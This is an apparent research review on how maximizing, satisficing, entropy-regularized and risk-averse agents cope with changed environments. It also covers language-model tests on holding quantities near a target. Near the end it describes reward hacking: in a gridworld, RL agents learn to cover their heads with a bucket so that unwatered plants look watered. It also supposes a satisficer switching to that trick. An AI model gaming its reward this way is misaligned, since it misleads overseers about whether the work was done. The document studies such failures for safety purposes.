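In another task, the robots had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the new hole position that made this hardest. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved only slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the entropy-regularized agent still succeeded, and neither did at greater distances. Eysenbach and Levine also compared agents with different bonus sizes (α) by moving the puck partway through an attempt. All the agents did well when the puck wasn't moved, but only the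 one with the largest α coped with the larger displacements.

Robust optimizers can achieve something similar. On tasks where the masses of objects changed after training, an agent with a large α was at least competitive with two algorithms that train against an adversary, and its main advantage over them was simplicity.

Adding noise to an ordinary maximizer doesn't have quite the same effect as entropy regularization. Eysenbach and Levine used a navigation task in which the agent had to pass some regions that carried a large penalty, and they later added a new obstacle. The entropy-regularized agent kept its randomness low near the penalized regions and raised it afterwards, and it often got past the obstacle. Noise also helped the ordinary maximizer get past the obstacle, but sent it into the penalized regions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring harm, but the penalty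 was part of the reward, so the agent had a reason to avoid those regions. If the designers had left the penalty out, the entropy bonus would not have given the agent a reason to avoid them.

Their test of changed *rewards* doesn't show whether an entropy-regularized agent would withstand a mistake a designer is likely to make. On four movement tasks, they scored each policy on its worst-case reward, and only the entropy-regularized agent did well. They calculated the worst case as the original reward minus the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action. On average, that equals reward plus entropy, which is exactly what this agent was trained to maximize, so its good score shows only that training worked.

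### A courier and twelve patterns of demand

*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) compares an entropy bonus with two other ways of making an agent robust. The agent is a courier on a grid of 25 cells, where items appear at random and vanish after ten steps. It loses one point for each move and earns 15 for each delivery. Enders and colleagues trained the agents on one pattern of demand and tested them on that pattern and eleven others.

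Their own method makes the agent averse to risk. Instead of the average return, the agent maximizes:

(1/β) × log(average of e^(β × return))

With a small negative β, this is roughly the average return minus a penalty for variance. Suppose one plan returns 10 for certain and another returns 5 or 17 with equal probability. The second has a higher average, 11, but with β = −0.1 it scores about 9.3, so the agent prefers the first. The agent accepts a lower average return, but it is still a maximizer because it searches as hard as any other optimizer for the best risk-adjusted score.

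Enders and colleagues used a simple rule as the baseline, which was to always take the most profitable item within reach. They trained an ordinary agent on each new pattern to serve as the ceiling. The middle column of the table shows how much of the ceiling's advantage over the baseline each method kept after the change.

| Method | Advantage kept after the change | Effect on the original pattern |
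| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 20% | (comparison) |
| Risk-averse agent | up to 53% | better, unless risk aversion is extreme |
| Entropy bonus | up to 60% | worse as the bonus grows |
| Random changes to the training data | about 60–80% | better with few changes, worse with many |

The best results came from an optimizer with more varied training. Enders and colleagues moved at least 40% of the items in the training data to random locations, so the agent couldn't rely on one pattern. This works only if designers can alter the training environment and have some idea of what might change. Random locations were a natural choice here because the shifts affected where items appeared. They might not have helped a courier who later faced blocked streets.

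The agent with the entropy bonus was slightly more robust than the risk-averse agent but performed worse in the original conditions. The researchers calculated that the risk-averse agent is the better choice if performance in those conditions counts for at least 37% of the total. Combining the two methods did not improve results further.

Enders and colleagues measured only reward, so their experiment doesn't show which method would do the least damage if a courier's score left out, say, the safety of pedestrians.

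### Optimizers that go on learning

The agents in the tests above had finished training when the change came. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) let agents keep learning after the change and measured how quickly they recovered. In one environment, a yellow key opens a door until, without warning, only a blue one does. In others, lava becomes safe to walk on or becomes harmful.

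Balloch compared three optimizers. PPO is a standard algorithm that learns directly from experience. Dreamer learns a model of the environment and trains inside it. WorldCloner, Balloch's own design, learns explicit rules about what each action does. When it detects an event that breaks those rules, it revises them and trains in a simulation built from the revised rules.

| Change | Dreamer | WorldCloner | PPO |
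| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different key opens the door | Fastest | Second | Slowest |
| Lava becomes safe, opening a shortcut | Never found it | Fastest | Slower |
| Lava becomes harmful | Joint fastest | Joint fastest | Slower, and never fully recovered |

If the lava became harmful, a satisficer's reward would fall below its threshold and it would start searching. But if the lava became safe, the satisficer's usual route would still be good enough, so it would have no reason to discover the shortcut. Dreamer missed the shortcut too, so a maximizing objective doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice new opportunities.

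Balloch also gave agents eleven different methods of exploring. Agents using NoisyNets, which adds learned noise to the neural network, adapted well both to the new key and to a change in the length of a simulated walker's thighs. This fits the results on entropy bonuses, where varied behaviour also helped agents cope with change. But an optimizer can get that variety from how it explores. In the key task, an algorithm's performance before the change was a poor predictor of its performance afterwards.

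Speed of recovery is an incomplete measure of success. One of Balloch's measures, the number of steps an agent needs to master the new task, leaves out runs that never mastered it, which makes unreliable methods look better than they are. It also doesn't count the damage done while learning. An agent that walks into newly harmful lava fifty times in quick succession may recover sooner than one that enters it twice and then proceeds cautiously.

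### Learners with a threshold

None of the agents so far had a threshold. Tatsuji Takahashi and colleagues have run many simulations of agents that do, using Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), the rule that multiplies an arm's share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall relative to the threshold. Shinriki and colleagues showed that RS ranks the arms as if it estimated each one's value as:

(1 − share of trials) × threshold + share of trials × average reward

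When the agent neglects an arm, that arm's share of trials falls and its estimate drifts back towards the threshold. Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting" because the agent still has all its data. Pseudo-forgetting sounds useful in a changing environment, where an arm that used to be bad may have improved.

However, the drift doesn't affect which arm the agent picks. Every arm's share has the same denominator, the total number of trials, so the ranking depends only on each arm's accumulated surplus over the threshold. An arm's surplus doesn't change while the agent isn't picking that arm.

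Suppose the threshold is 0.6. An agent has tried arm A 900 times, with an average reward of 0.8, and arm B 100 times, with an average of 0.2. A's accumulated surplus is 900 × 0.2 = 180 and B's is 100 × −0.4 = −40. The arms then swap average rewards. Each further trial of A lowers its total by 0.4 on average, so it takes about 550 trials for A's total to fall below B's and the agent to go back to B. If the agent averaged only A's last 50 rewards, that average would typically fall below 0.6 after 17 trials.

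A natural test would therefore compare RS with optimizers that use a sliding window or give less weight to old rewards. No such comparison seems to have been published. Shinriki and colleagues kept the arms fixed, as did Tamatsukuri and Takahashi.

The algorithm in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* reduces the weight of old trial counts by 1% per step, so a count loses half its weight in 69 steps. It had lower regret than four optimizing algorithms, both on artificial data and on a task of recognizing faults from space shuttle sensors. But conditions didn't change in either test, so the results can't show whether the fading helps when they do. The artificial test also favoured the satisficer, because its threshold of 0.65 was close to the ideal value of 0.7 and the optimizers had no comparable information.

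*The pursuit of happiness*, a study of why people compare their rewards with an aspiration level, includes an experiment with ten arms that stay the same for 5,000 steps. The table gives the average total reward.

| Agent | Total reward |
| --- | --- |
| Reward learner without an aspiration, 10% random choices | 4,384 |
| Learner with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 | 4,649 |
| Learner whose aspiration rises from 2 to 3.5 | 4,796 |
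| UCB, a standard optimizer | 4,876 |

The learners with aspirations beat the plain reward learner, but not because they accepted rewards that were good enough. An aspiration of 3.5 was far out of reach, since even UCB averaged less than 1 per step. When every arm falls short of an agent's aspiration, the agent keeps trying others until it has learned how bad each one is. The plain learner never stopped making random choices, which must account for much of its loss.

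### Language models with a target to hold

Designers can also tell a language model to keep a quantity within limits, instead of building a threshold into the learning rule. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. The model had to keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps while random fluctuations pushed it up and down. At each step, the model could add to the quantity or wait. Each unit added earned a point, but whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost ten points per step for every unit of difference.

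Both models largely succeeded when they managed one quantity. When they managed two independent quantities, both sometimes drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was 227 above target. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until the excess was nearly 11,000.

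The models weren't optimizing their score in these failures, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to runaway optimizers. Near the end of the worst run, GPT-4o mini added 325 units in one step, which earned it 325 points but lost it about 110,000 for the excess. A competent maximizer of the total score would have held both quantities near their targets, because that policy scored highest.

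The same is true of another test, in which the model divided ten units per step between two totals and lost points if they became unequal. Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one total for most of a run, ending with 1,076 against 154. By then it was gaining about one point and losing 460 at each step. A hint about the need for balance improved results but didn't eliminate the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent actions, all of which they could see in the conversation. This would explain the steady increases of five units. It would also explain why GPT-4o mini, in one test, harvested a renewable resource in a repeating cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units even though the stock was at its maximum and it could have taken more, which a drive to maximize doesn't explain. The researchers also suggest that models fall back on maximizing when they are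 uncertain, or have trouble keeping track of several objectives. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

It is unclear how common the failures are. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each model ten times on each task and identified the patterns by reading the logs, but didn't report overall failure rates. They also didn't include a maximizing agent for comparison. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the results may not apply to current ones.

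The rules also stayed the same throughout, so the models faced random fluctuations but no lasting change. Still, copying past actions would be a serious handicap after a lasting change, because the model's record would be full of actions that used to work. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in their summary, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. They also cite Vending-Bench, in which language models ran a simulated vending machine and every model broke down in some runs. Profit has no upper limit, so breakdowns over long tasks also happen with unbounded goals.

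Newer models differ in how readily they stop. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. The two Claude models settled on a stable prompt in every run, while GPT-4o almost never did. Grok-4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3 Pro tended to keep adding words, at least under some instructions. All six started under the same conditions, so the tendency to stop seems to depend on the model as well as the task. But the models had no numerical target to reach, and their environment didn't change.

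### A wrong goal in a changed environment

None of these experiments combines an error in the goal with a change in the environment. Carey tested quantilizers with flawed rewards in environments that stayed the same, as did Everitt and colleagues. Eysenbach and Levine proved a guarantee that covers simultaneous changes in reward and dynamics, but tested the two separately. Enders and colleagues changed the environment but kept the reward correct.

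Leike and colleagues argued for treating the two problems separately because an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust. A better agent therefore has an incentive to solve that problem itself, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They concluded that researchers should probably give priority to faulty rewards.

Their set of environments would be a good starting point for a combined test, because each has a hidden performance score as well as the reward the agent sees. In one, the agent waters tomato plants and gets a reward for every plant that *looks* watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. Rainbow and A2C both learned to use the bucket. At each step, a watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out, and an experimenter could raise that chance after training.

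An invented example shows what separate tests could miss. Suppose there are ten plants, and honest work keeps eight watered. A satisficer with a threshold of seven that chose at random between honest work and the bucket would use the bucket half the time. If the plants then dried out faster and honest work kept only five watered, only the bucket would pass, so the satisficer would always use it. A maximizer would have used it from the start. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, drawing on the behavior of people who used the bucket 1% of the time, would use it at most 10% of the time before and after the change.

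A test would show that faster drying had removed the satisficer's safety advantage only if it used an inaccurate reward and also changed the drying rate. With an accurate reward, we would see only that the satisficer's score had fallen, and with a fixed drying rate, we would see only that it was safer than the maximizer.
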